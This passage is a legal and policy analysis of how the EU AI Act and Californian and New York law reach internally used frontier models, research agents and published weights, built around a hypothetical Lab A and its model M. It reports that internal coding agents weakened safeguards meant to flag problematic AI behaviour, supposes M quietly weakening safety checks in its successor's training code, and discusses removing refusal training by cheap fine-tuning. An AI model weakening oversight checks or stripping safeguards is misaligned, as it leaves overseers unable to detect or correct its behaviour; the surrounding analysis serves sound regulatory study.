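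Keeping M's output out of Dublin is harder, because engineers in one company usually share code, and the Dublin team would regularly open files that M had partly written. But Lab A hardly needs to prevent this. The integration rule in Recital 97 applies only if someone has put a system into service or made it available on the market, and the Dublin team does neither by reading M's code. Lab A would therefore face only the light duties that come with the output trigger.

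### American duties on internal use

California's SB 53 applies to M even if only people in San Francisco use it. A large developer's published risk plan must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether internal use was involved.

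New York's version is nearly identical, though it would not apply if Lab A kept all its work on M in California.

The main weakness in both laws is the word "extensively". A large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines the term, which could refer to how long the company has used the model, how many people use it, or how much the company relies on the results. If 3,000 office workers ask M to shorten their emails while thirty researchers let it run training experiments day and night, the office workers look like the more extensive users, but the researchers' work is more dangerous. Lab A could reasonably argue that a small research team's use never reached the threshold.

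Lab A would also not have to publish a report on M, because M has no outside users. Californians might learn from the risk plan how Lab A handles internal models in general, but not that M exists. Huxiu notes that the Illinois law expressly mentions development but also ties its main disclosure duties to release.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, describes the dangers of internal models well but does little about them. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for scheming and loss of control, and it enforces this by forbidding companies to deploy a system without complying. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect Lab A if it never meant to release M. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful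 internal system for years, in breach of its duty to take part in the testing, without the ban affecting it.

### Checks at fixed moments

Suppose Lab A tests M thoroughly in January and finds the risks acceptable. In February it trains M on the company's own code every night, connects it to two other models and lets it start training runs. No single step looks important, but by March M can do things nobody tested for in January. The quarterly summary may still rely on the January results.

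A model used inside a lab can keep changing after it is tested, which Kwon and Casper call the problem of static compliance. Released models change more slowly, because customers complain when a product behaves differently every week. Inside a lab nobody needs a stable version, and one tested model can become a dozen variants for different teams. Gradual change also makes it hard to tell when an experiment became a tool the company relies on, so a law that requires tests "before deployment" may have no clear point at which it applies.

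In California the developer decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice does better by linking new assessments to events, such as a model getting more computing power or access to more tools. But the provider judges whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case, and Lab A could honestly decide that each of February's changes was too small to do so.

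### Regulators who can't see the model

A regulator also has to know that an internal model exists before asking about it. Released models attract reviews, complaints and researchers who publish their faults, but internal models don't. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to show that a law applies, but often can't legally demand it until the law applies.

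For example, someone tells the EU's AI Office that engineers in Dublin are using M, an unreleased model. The Office asks Lab A about M. Lab A replies that M is not on the EU market, so the Act's rules on models give the Office no right to an answer. The logs that would show who uses M, and where, are on Lab A's servers. The Commission's power to evaluate models, which Stan says extends to unreleased models, is little use against a company that denies having placed the model on the market.

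Even if Lab A accepted that the Act applied, the European Commission would see little. Kwon and Casper note that the Code ties its detailed reports on individual models to market placement, so for purely internal models the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, two other civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell make the broader complaint that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

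### What might fill the gap

Legislators could extend New York's register of large developers to list each internal model trained with more than 10^26 operations and where staff use it. Lab A could still lie, but officials would know what to ask about, and they could punish a false entry more easily than a failure to disclose.

Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. But employees have to recognise that something is wrong, and most people hesitate to risk a well-paid job. Reports also tend to come late, after something has alarmed somebody.

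Outside evaluators who work inside a lab can see its normal operations and watch a model change from week to week. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like employees have. Anthropic, which compared them to resident bank examiners, cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR and Pistillo's employer, Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

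Bank examiners, however, work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the labs with the most to hide are the least likely to invite outsiders. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Those teams would not depend on a lab's goodwill, but the main labs are in the United States, so the EU would need consent from the labs or the US government.

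Martino Lena supports access but thinks it is only a first step, because labs decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to the labs. An EU team at Lab A could then see that M had passed its tests and that Lab A had stopped testing after two weeks.

Legislators could also rewrite the trigger. Kwon and Casper suggest basing it on what a system does, such as whether it performs work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This test would fit the danger well, but a regulator would struggle to verify it. Kwon and Casper also mention a limit on the total compute a company uses to run a model, which is easier to count.

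Such a limit would give "extensively" a definite meaning. With 500 billion parameters, M needs about 10^12 operations to process one token. If 1,000 researchers each run agents that process 100 million tokens a day, Lab A uses 10^23 operations a day and would reach a limit of 10^25 after 100 days. But a million harmless summaries would count as much toward the limit as a million attempts to break into a server, and M could do something dangerous on the first day.

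### The case against covering internal use

Labs try many variants of a model before they find a good one. If each experiment required a formal assessment, researchers would run fewer of them, including fewer safety tests. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by exempting research and testing done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Kwon and Casper accept that a line drawn in the wrong place could burden legitimate research, which is one reason the boundary has stayed vague.

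Companies also have secrets worth protecting, and a file describing the abilities and weaknesses of every unreleased model would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle sensitive information, so this risk is more a reason for secure files and careful officials than for keeping no files. It is a stronger reason not to send the details to several dozen governments.

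The EU faces a practical objection in particular. If a few staff logins in Dublin bring M under Article 55, labs have a reason to keep their best tools away from European engineers or to hire fewer of them. Europe would get less of the research and be no safer, because M would still be running in San Francisco.

These objections are strongest for early experiments and weakest for a model that a thousand people use every day and that has access to the company's servers. Kwon and Casper argue that developers already test and secure comparable models when they release them, and should not be able to skip those steps by keeping a model in-house. That seems right for the largest labs, since much of the extra work would be documenting what a careful lab already does.

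### How the triggers perform

The output trigger covers M poorly. It doesn't apply while M's output stays in California, and when the output reaches Dublin, the resulting duties are unrelated to M's dangers.

The access trigger, on its ordinary meaning, doesn't cover M either, because Lab A supplies M to nobody. Recital 97 might make the trigger apply where staff in the EU use a system built on M. But the Commission would first have to find out about that use and then win a difficult case, and Lab A could avoid future coverage by cancelling the EU staff's 50 logins.

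Compute is the best way to identify M, but Lab A counts the compute, and the total doesn't connect M to any particular government.

The domicile trigger is the only one of the four that reliably connects an internal model to a government. Combined with a compute threshold, it already gives Lab A duties in California aimed at the right risks. Those duties are limited, and state officials have no independent way to check the summaries they receive. EU officials may not know the model exists.

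## Do research agents fall under the research exemption?

If Lab A keeps model M in-house, the obvious use for M is helping to build the next model. The EU AI Act might apply to that use through some of the routes in the previous section. But the work is research, and the Act exempts some research, so Lab A could argue that M is outside the Act even if its Dublin engineers use M every day.

### What research agents do in late 2026

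OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) breaks AI research into steps. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. Agents now help with most of these steps. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a member of OpenAI's research staff worked. People still chose what to work on and judged the results.

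A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents completed 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

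OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the agents. The rise would overstate progress if researchers had learned to delegate the easy tasks, but the September post found that they delegated more complex work as the year went on.

### Two exemptions

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions, and the 2026 amendments left both unchanged. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) call Article 2(6) the "scientific-use" exemption. It exempts systems and models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed" for science and put into service with science as their "sole purpose". Article 2(8), the "development-phase" exemption, exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

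A university that builds software to analyse images of tumours has the scientific-use exemption as long as it uses the software only in laboratory studies. A company training a diagnostic tool that it plans to sell has the development-phase exemption instead, until it sells the tool or a hospital starts using it.

M is harder to classify because it is both a product of research and a tool for it. Pistillo points out that Article 2(8) concerns research on a model, not research that a model carries out. The development-phase exemption covered Lab A's experiments with ways to train M. Now that M writes code for Lab A's staff, the exemption covers the unfinished successor that M is working on, but no longer covers M as a working tool. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, since it states that AI systems used in research should stay under the Act unless they are built and used solely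 for science.

Lab A can't easily use the scientific-use exemption either, because it trained M for almost any task, not specifically for science. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a commercial tool for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The tool is not exempt, because its developer made it for another purpose. They admit this can be illogical, because two identical systems doing identical research could have different legal positions.

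Lab A might have a stronger claim to the exemption if it built a separate research assistant on top of M and used it only for science. Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, and Pistillo leaves open whether a purpose-built system could be exempt when the model inside it is not.

The definition of a general-purpose model may help Lab A more than either exemption. Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The research doesn't have to be scientific, so the exclusion could cover work on a commercial successor. But "before" fits a prototype on its way to release better than a model that Lab A never intends to sell. Under Recital 97, M might also count as already on the market if staff in the EU use a system built on it.

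### What counts as scientific research?

Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. EU law has no single definition of scientific research, so lawyers borrow definitions from other fields.

Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes the same distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific work to develop a product or further develop a substance, such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. For example, a chemist who tests two grams of a new solvent in a fume cupboard is doing scientific research, while a firm that puts five tonnes through a pilot plant to see whether it can sell the solvent is doing product-oriented research.

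Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. Some AI research passes both. Researchers sometimes train small "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault such as deceptiveness, to study how the fault arises and whether safety training removes it. Others investigate what computations happen inside a network. But work on using chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in current products, is product-oriented.

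M's work on its successor fails both tests because Lab A wants to sell the successor and the work is on an industrial scale. If Lab A had 1,000 researchers and used agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August, its agents would do 3,100 days of work every working day.

EU data-protection law uses a broader idea of scientific research, which under Recital 159 of the GDPR includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. By that standard, Lab A's work on the successor would probably count as scientific research, but it would still have to meet the "sole purpose" condition.

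Pistillo accepts that the chemicals analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is vast, and the paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors, yet the work was clearly science. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a lab might publish a new learning method as pure science and then build its next commercial model on it.

The chemicals analogy is still the better guide to purpose, because Recital 25 separates science from product development and the GDPR's definition would merge them. A broad definition would also remove more protection under the AI Act, since Article 2(6) exempts research from the whole Act, whereas data-protection law relaxes only some of its rules. The analogy is weaker on scale, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit and a court would have to invent one. This is legal analysis, as no court has yet decided how either exemption applies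 to research agents.

### From M to its successor

Call the successor N. Suppose that M writes N's training code in California and Lab A later sells N in Europe.

| Step | Does anyone use M's output in the EU? | What the Act covers |
|---|---|---|
| M writes training code in San Francisco | No | Not M |
| Lab A runs the code in a Texas data centre, which produces N | No | Not M |
| M tests N, and researchers in San Francisco read the results | No | Not M |
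| Lab A sells access to N in France | Probably not | N, with Article 55 duties |
| A customer in Lyon asks N a question | No, because the answer is N's output | N, with Article 55 duties |

Small changes in the facts would alter the table. If Lab A rented its data centre in Finland, M's code would run in the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) would probably apply to Lab A as M's deployer. Lab A would then have the light duties from the Munich example.

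A regulator might argue that every customer of N in France uses M's code indirectly. That stretches the wording, much as it would to say that a driver uses the instructions given to the robot that welded the car. The argument is stronger for code that Lab A delivers with the product. If Lab A installs N on a hospital's servers in Lyon, and M wrote the software that runs N there, the hospital is using M's output in France.

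Meszaros and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's reach. They think moving work outside the EU is unlikely to avoid it, because the Act applies to any system that affects people in the Union. This reading is broader than Article 2(1)(c), which depends on where someone uses an output. M's work may affect N's customers in France even if they don't use anything M produced.

The scope of the exemptions therefore makes little difference to Lab A in California, because an exemption matters only once a trigger applies, and no EU trigger applies to M there. A rival lab in Paris using the same kind of agent would be a deployer located in the EU and would need an exemption to escape the Act. Reading the exemptions narrowly would add duties for the Paris lab but not for Lab A.

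### Risks that arise before the sale

If Lab A sells N in Europe, it must evaluate N under Article 55. But testing N doesn't deal with every risk of using M to build it, so it still matters that M escapes the Act.

One such risk is that AI research speeds up until no one can check the results in time. METR, which has staff inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's scores on a benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. If overall progress kept pace with the index, a year's worth would take a little over six months, and the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit would have about half as long to examine each generation of models.

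AI labs take the risks of self-improving systems seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems can fully build their own successors, securing and monitoring them becomes much more important. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said in September it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown.

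Outsiders can see little of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

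M could also pass flaws on to N. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Suppose M makes 2,000 changes to N's training code, two of them weaken a safety check, and Lab A's staff read one change in ten. Even if they recognise every bad change they read, they have an 81% chance of missing both and about a 1% chance of catching both. Testing N afterwards might reveal the damage, but tests written by M might have the same flaws.

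The EU's rules give officials a partial view of the process. Article 55 duties apply throughout a covered model's life, including during development, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Pistillo quotes measures that require signatories to outline how they expect to develop a model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If Lab A had signed the Code, it would have to test whether N could do M's job and might have to mention M in its report on N, but it would not have to evaluate M.

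The AI Office is at least following the automation of AI research. Uuk lists it among the topics in a review of recent developments that the Office presented to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026.

### An attack on encryption

A research agent can also work on subjects other than AI. Suppose Lab A uses M to study lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. M finds a new attack on some of these methods, and Lab A publishes the attack on its website but keeps M in-house.

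A bank's security team in Frankfurt could use the result on the day it appeared, even though the model that produced this output was available only inside an American company. On a natural reading, Article 2(1)(c) would therefore apply to Lab A as the deployer of the system that found the attack. Lab A would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this use, because the European Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as foreseeing its use in the EU.

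The scientific-use exemption does not cover M. Mathematics is much closer to pure science than writing code for a commercial successor, but Lab A did not build M for science alone, so M fails the "specifically developed" condition. Lab A would then have the same light duties as in the Munich example, none of which would help to decide whether publishing the attack was safe.

The exemption could cover more dangerous cases. Suppose an institute in Zurich trains a model solely to study encryption, and the model finds a way to read real bank traffic. The model and its output would both be exempt, even if criminals in the EU used the method immediately, because the exemption depends on why the institute built the model, not on what the output can do.

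Publishing such an attack also brings the lab under the Act, even though publication gives European banks time to change their encryption. If a lab in California found the attack and kept it secret, nobody in the EU would be using the output, so Article 2(1)(c) would not apply. The banks would then be exposed, without warning, to anyone who stole the method.

### How wide should the exemption be?

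Recital 25 begins with the principle that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research, which supports a wide exemption. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act could undermine research. Academics who build a high-risk system may need to run and document a risk-management process for the system's whole life, and most lack both the staff and the money to do so. A university team can also lose the scientific-use exemption by sharing its work in the normal way, since Article 2(6) refers to putting a system into service but does not mention placing it on the market.

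That warning dates from June 2025, and some of the danger has since receded. The Commission's guidelines now make a company or university that adapts someone else's general-purpose model responsible for it only after a very large modification, which very few doctoral students would make. The worry about high-risk systems remains, though the duties for those systems don't start until December 2027.

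The case for a narrow exemption is that large labs could exploit a broad one. Meszaros and colleagues warn of regulatory arbitrage, meaning that companies may call commercial work research to avoid the rules. Intentions also change during a project, and a regulator would struggle to prove what they were at the start. The label "researcher" is not much help in deciding who should be exempt, because in its September figures OpenAI applied it to everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If that label were enough for an exemption, a frontier lab could exempt much of its main business.

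Wernick and Meding don't want that result. They note that some commentators would let company units such as Google Health use the scientific exemption in certain circumstances, but they warn against reading it so generously that it weakens companies' duties. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, but they lack wording that protects a student in Tübingen without also protecting Lab A.

Scale could be a better basis for the exemption than purpose. Legislators could keep a broad exemption for models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute and, above it, exempt only research that is not aimed at a product. A public institute that trained a very large model for science would keep its exemption, while Lab A could not claim one by describing its work on N as science. This would require amending Article 2(6), which contains no compute threshold.

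### How each trigger handles a research agent

The output trigger doesn't apply to M's most consequential work, its training code, if that code stays in California, however much it changes the next model. The trigger would probably apply to an encryption attack that Lab A posted online. In either case, it creates no duty to test the agent.

An access trigger applies to N as soon as Lab A sells it in Europe, and the duties fit N's own risks. M is not covered unless Lab A also supplies it in the EU, so officials would learn about M's role mainly from what Lab A wrote about N.

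Compute thresholds identify M as a powerful model, but they don't distinguish between M editing emails and M rewriting a safety test. Rules for one model can also shift work to other models. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of that computing, so the total hardly changed. A duty that applied only above a threshold might likewise encourage a lab to assign more research to a model just below it.

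The domicile trigger is the only one that covers M while it does this work in California. The state's law requires Lab A to assess the risk that M evades the lab's oversight, which would include some kinds of sabotage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers dangers such as help with weapons, serious crimes without human oversight, and loss of control, and does not include faster research.

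The EU's Code of Practice lists automated research as a risk, but the EU's rules don't apply to M. California's rules do apply, but they let Lab A decide whether automated research is a risk. Under those rules, a lab that adds this risk to its published plan must follow the plan, but the lab chooses the threshold and can change it.

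## Who is answerable once the weights are published?

If Lab A publishes M's weights, anyone can use M for research, homework or hacking without telling the company. At one byte each, M's 500 billion parameters make a 500-gigabyte file, which a one-gigabit office connection can download in a little over an hour. Deleting the file from Lab A's website won't delete the copies other people have already downloaded.

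### What the developer gives up

While M runs only on Lab A's computers, the company can watch for suspicious requests, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard or switch M off. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of this, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

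The criminal in Singapore who attacked the Lyon hospital used a login, which Lab A could cancel. With his own copy of M, he would need only a server. Eight H100 chips have enough memory to hold M, and renting them at about $3 an hour each would cost him about $24 an hour.

Some published models hardly refuse anything. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply tried again a few times. V4-Pro was also cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task at list prices, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

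### What the EU requires of the publisher

Lab A meets the access trigger on the day it publishes M if people in the EU can download the weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Lab A is the provider even if another company runs the repository.

The Act excuses open-source models from some duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | M |
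|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for officials | Excused | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Excused | Required |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. It also can't make money from the model. Bird & Bird note that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, requires users to buy its technical support to run it, or offers it on a platform that earns money from advertising.

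M gets no exemption because it is presumed to have systemic risk, which seems right, since the most capable models are the most dangerous to publish. Lab A can test M before the upload as well as any other lab could, but several of the heavier duties assume that it still controls M afterwards. It must still report serious incidents, but without logs it would probably learn of an attack from the news. The security duty exists partly to prevent theft, and that purpose makes little sense for a file that Lab A gives away. Lab A could publish a safer version of M, but nobody would have to install it.

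The Commission's enforcement powers have the same weakness. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which run on computers that OpenAI controls. If the Commission ordered Lab A to recall M, the lab could take down its upload, but everyone who had already downloaded M would still have it.

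Lab A might also try to avoid the Act by publishing M under a licence that forbids use in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe becomes the provider instead.

The EU AI Act's Article 55 duties are harder to assign when there is no product. Suppose someone in Seoul copies Lab A's model M to a website that Europeans can open, and a gang in Marseille downloads it from there. The person in Seoul didn't develop M, and the gang sells nothing. The Commission could argue that Lab A had supplied M in Europe all along if its own download page worked in Paris. That argument would be much weaker if Lab A had blocked European connections.

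### People who change the model

Most people who adapt M will not become its provider, because the Commission's indicative test is whether they used more than a third of M's original training compute. Removing M's safeguards takes far less compute. Fine-tuning M on ten million tokens of examples in which it obeys harmful requests would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of that threshold.

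The European Commission could still argue that this person is a provider, since the one-third test is only indicative and removing safeguards makes M riskier. Even then, it would ask them only to document the modification and any new training data, unless they had also taken on the systemic-risk duties. Someone who removes safeguards to commit crimes is unlikely to produce these documents.

Lab A should therefore be responsible for addressing the risk from small changes like this before it publishes M. The guidelines hold those who make large changes responsible partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. But Lab A can easily foresee that somebody will remove M's refusals, so it should also test M without them before release.

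### The user abroad

The output trigger is more useful here than it was for internal models. Suppose a company in Jakarta downloads M, runs it on its own servers and screens loan applicants for a lender in Milan. Lab A doesn't know the company exists. The access trigger makes Lab A answerable for M, but it doesn't cover the company, which has supplied nothing in Europe. Article 2(1)(c) covers the company as a deployer because the lender uses its results in Italy.

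The Jakarta company is the right one to hold responsible, because it decides what M does, which data M receives and whether anyone checks its answers. From December 2027 the company would have high-risk duties that fit those decisions. An Italian regulator could also find it through the lender, which has a contract with it and pays its invoices.

The regulator would have much more trouble without such a customer. Suppose residents of Milan receive thousands of convincing emails that appear to come from their banks. If the sender had used M through Lab A's service, Lab A might have an account name, a payment record and a log of the requests. If he used a downloaded copy, investigators may be unable to tell from the text which model wrote the emails, let alone where the server is. If the police find the sender, they will charge him with fraud, and a breach of the AI Act's transparency duties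 would add little to that.

The EU AI Act also exempts some people who could cause harm, because its definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A student in Buenos Aires who uses M to make a fake speech by a Spanish politician, purely as a joke, may therefore have no duty to label it, even if many people in Spain believe it.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. If a hobbyist built a free hacking tool around M, he might at most have to mark the text that the tool generates, because hacking tools are not on the high-risk list.

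### What happened with DeepSeek

European regulators have already tried to act against a company that had published its weights. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, regulators in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face.

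Italy's data-protection authority banned the app because it was concerned about users' personal data. Banning the app but not the weights was reasonable for that purpose, since a firm in Turin that runs the model on its own server doesn't have to send any data to China. The episode shows how little such a ban would achieve if the danger lay in what the model could do, though it doesn't show much about whether a ban would protect privacy.

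It also didn't test the AI Act's rules on models, which didn't apply until August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek still has some time for the model it published in January 2025.

CEPS argues that the Act's wording is mostly adequate because the Act already covers foreign developers that place models on the European market and requires them to appoint a representative. A representative can receive letters and pass on fines, but has no control over copies on other people's computers. If a company with no staff or assets in Europe ignored a fine, the Commission would find it hard to collect.

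### How long before open models catch up?

Since regulators can do so little once weights are published, it matters how long dangerous abilities exist only in closed models. During that time, developers can still limit who uses their models, and defenders can fix their software.

In general ability, the best open models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

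The gap in hacking ability is wider. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open model. A few months earlier, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but said it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

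These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

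A model can do damage well before it matches the best models. Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

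Suppose another lab announces a closed model as good at hacking as Mythos, and an open model matches it six to seven months later. If ENISA had to wait five months for access, as it did with Mythos, it would have one or two months to use the closed model for defence before criminals could download something similar.

Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would give a government with authority over the developer more time than the published gaps suggest, provided it knows about those models.

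### Before and after the upload

| Trigger | While Lab A still controls M | After Lab A publishes M |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Makes Lab A notify the Commission if it plans a European release | Adds no duties for people who only run M |
| Domicile | Lets California require a risk plan; a stronger law could stop the release | Lets California punish Lab A but not retrieve the copies |
| Access | Doesn't apply until Lab A supplies M to someone | Applies to Lab A in many countries at once |
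| Output | Depends on where people use M's results | Covers foreign businesses that send M's results into the EU |

When Lab A publishes M's weights, it sets off the access trigger just once, by making M available in every country where people can open its website. Each of those governments may have authority over the company, but none of them can then bargain with it over whether M stays available, because Lab A no longer decides that.

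A home government could intervene earlier. But China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public, and Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Both countries have commercial reasons to let their companies publish. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had too few computers to serve them. By publishing the weights, Moonshot could spread its model through other companies' computers.

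California's duties at release, such as publishing a report, would apply to M, but its frontier law gives the state no power to forbid the release.

### The case for publishing

Open models have clear benefits. AISI warns about their dangers but also uses them in its safety research, some of which requires access to the weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, and can adapt it to its own work. Rival firms can offer the same model, which helps keep prices down.

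Small communities benefit too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a mobile signal.

Europe has a further reason to want open models. CEPS reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5, offline worldwide three days after Fable 5's release, and that Europe had no say. A bank in Madrid that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 would have had to replace it at once. No foreign government could have switched off an open model that the bank had downloaded, but regulators fear M because they couldn't switch it off either.

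These benefits don't all justify publishing a model like M. A phone app for cassava needs only a small model, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Independence is a stronger argument for publishing very capable models, because a bank may need one. But the bank would still depend on American or Chinese labs to publish the next version, since most open models come from those two countries. Scrutiny is limited as well. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the usual definition of open source requires, so outsiders can examine the weights but can't check what the models were trained on.

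### Checking before release

Nobody can undo publication, so regulators would do best to examine a model before its weights are released. The Commission can already evaluate unreleased models that the Act covers, and CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking ability itself instead of relying on what developers report. For an open release, that should include testing the model with its safeguards removed, since others will remove them.

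Developers sometimes leave little time to test a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That gave outsiders twelve days to test the model while Moonshot could still withdraw it. The EU's small evaluation unit would struggle to examine it properly in that time.

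Legislators could require a longer wait, with the most capable models available only as a service for, say, 90 days before their developers may publish the weights. Outside researchers could then find dangers the lab had missed, and the lab could still decide not to publish.

The main objection to a waiting period is that it would protect closed labs from competition. A 90-day wait would have put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 142 days behind the closed frontier, instead of 64, at the release of its weights. Companies that never publish their weights would face no delay. Governments might also extend the wait whenever a model embarrassed them or threatened a favoured company. A fixed period that ended unless officials showed evidence of a serious danger would reduce that risk.

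The rule would also be hard to enforce abroad. If Moonshot refused to wait, it could keep its service out of Europe and upload the weights to a Chinese website. European businesses might avoid the model for legal reasons, but criminals would download it on the first day. The rule would work better if the United States and China also adopted it.

### Hosting platforms

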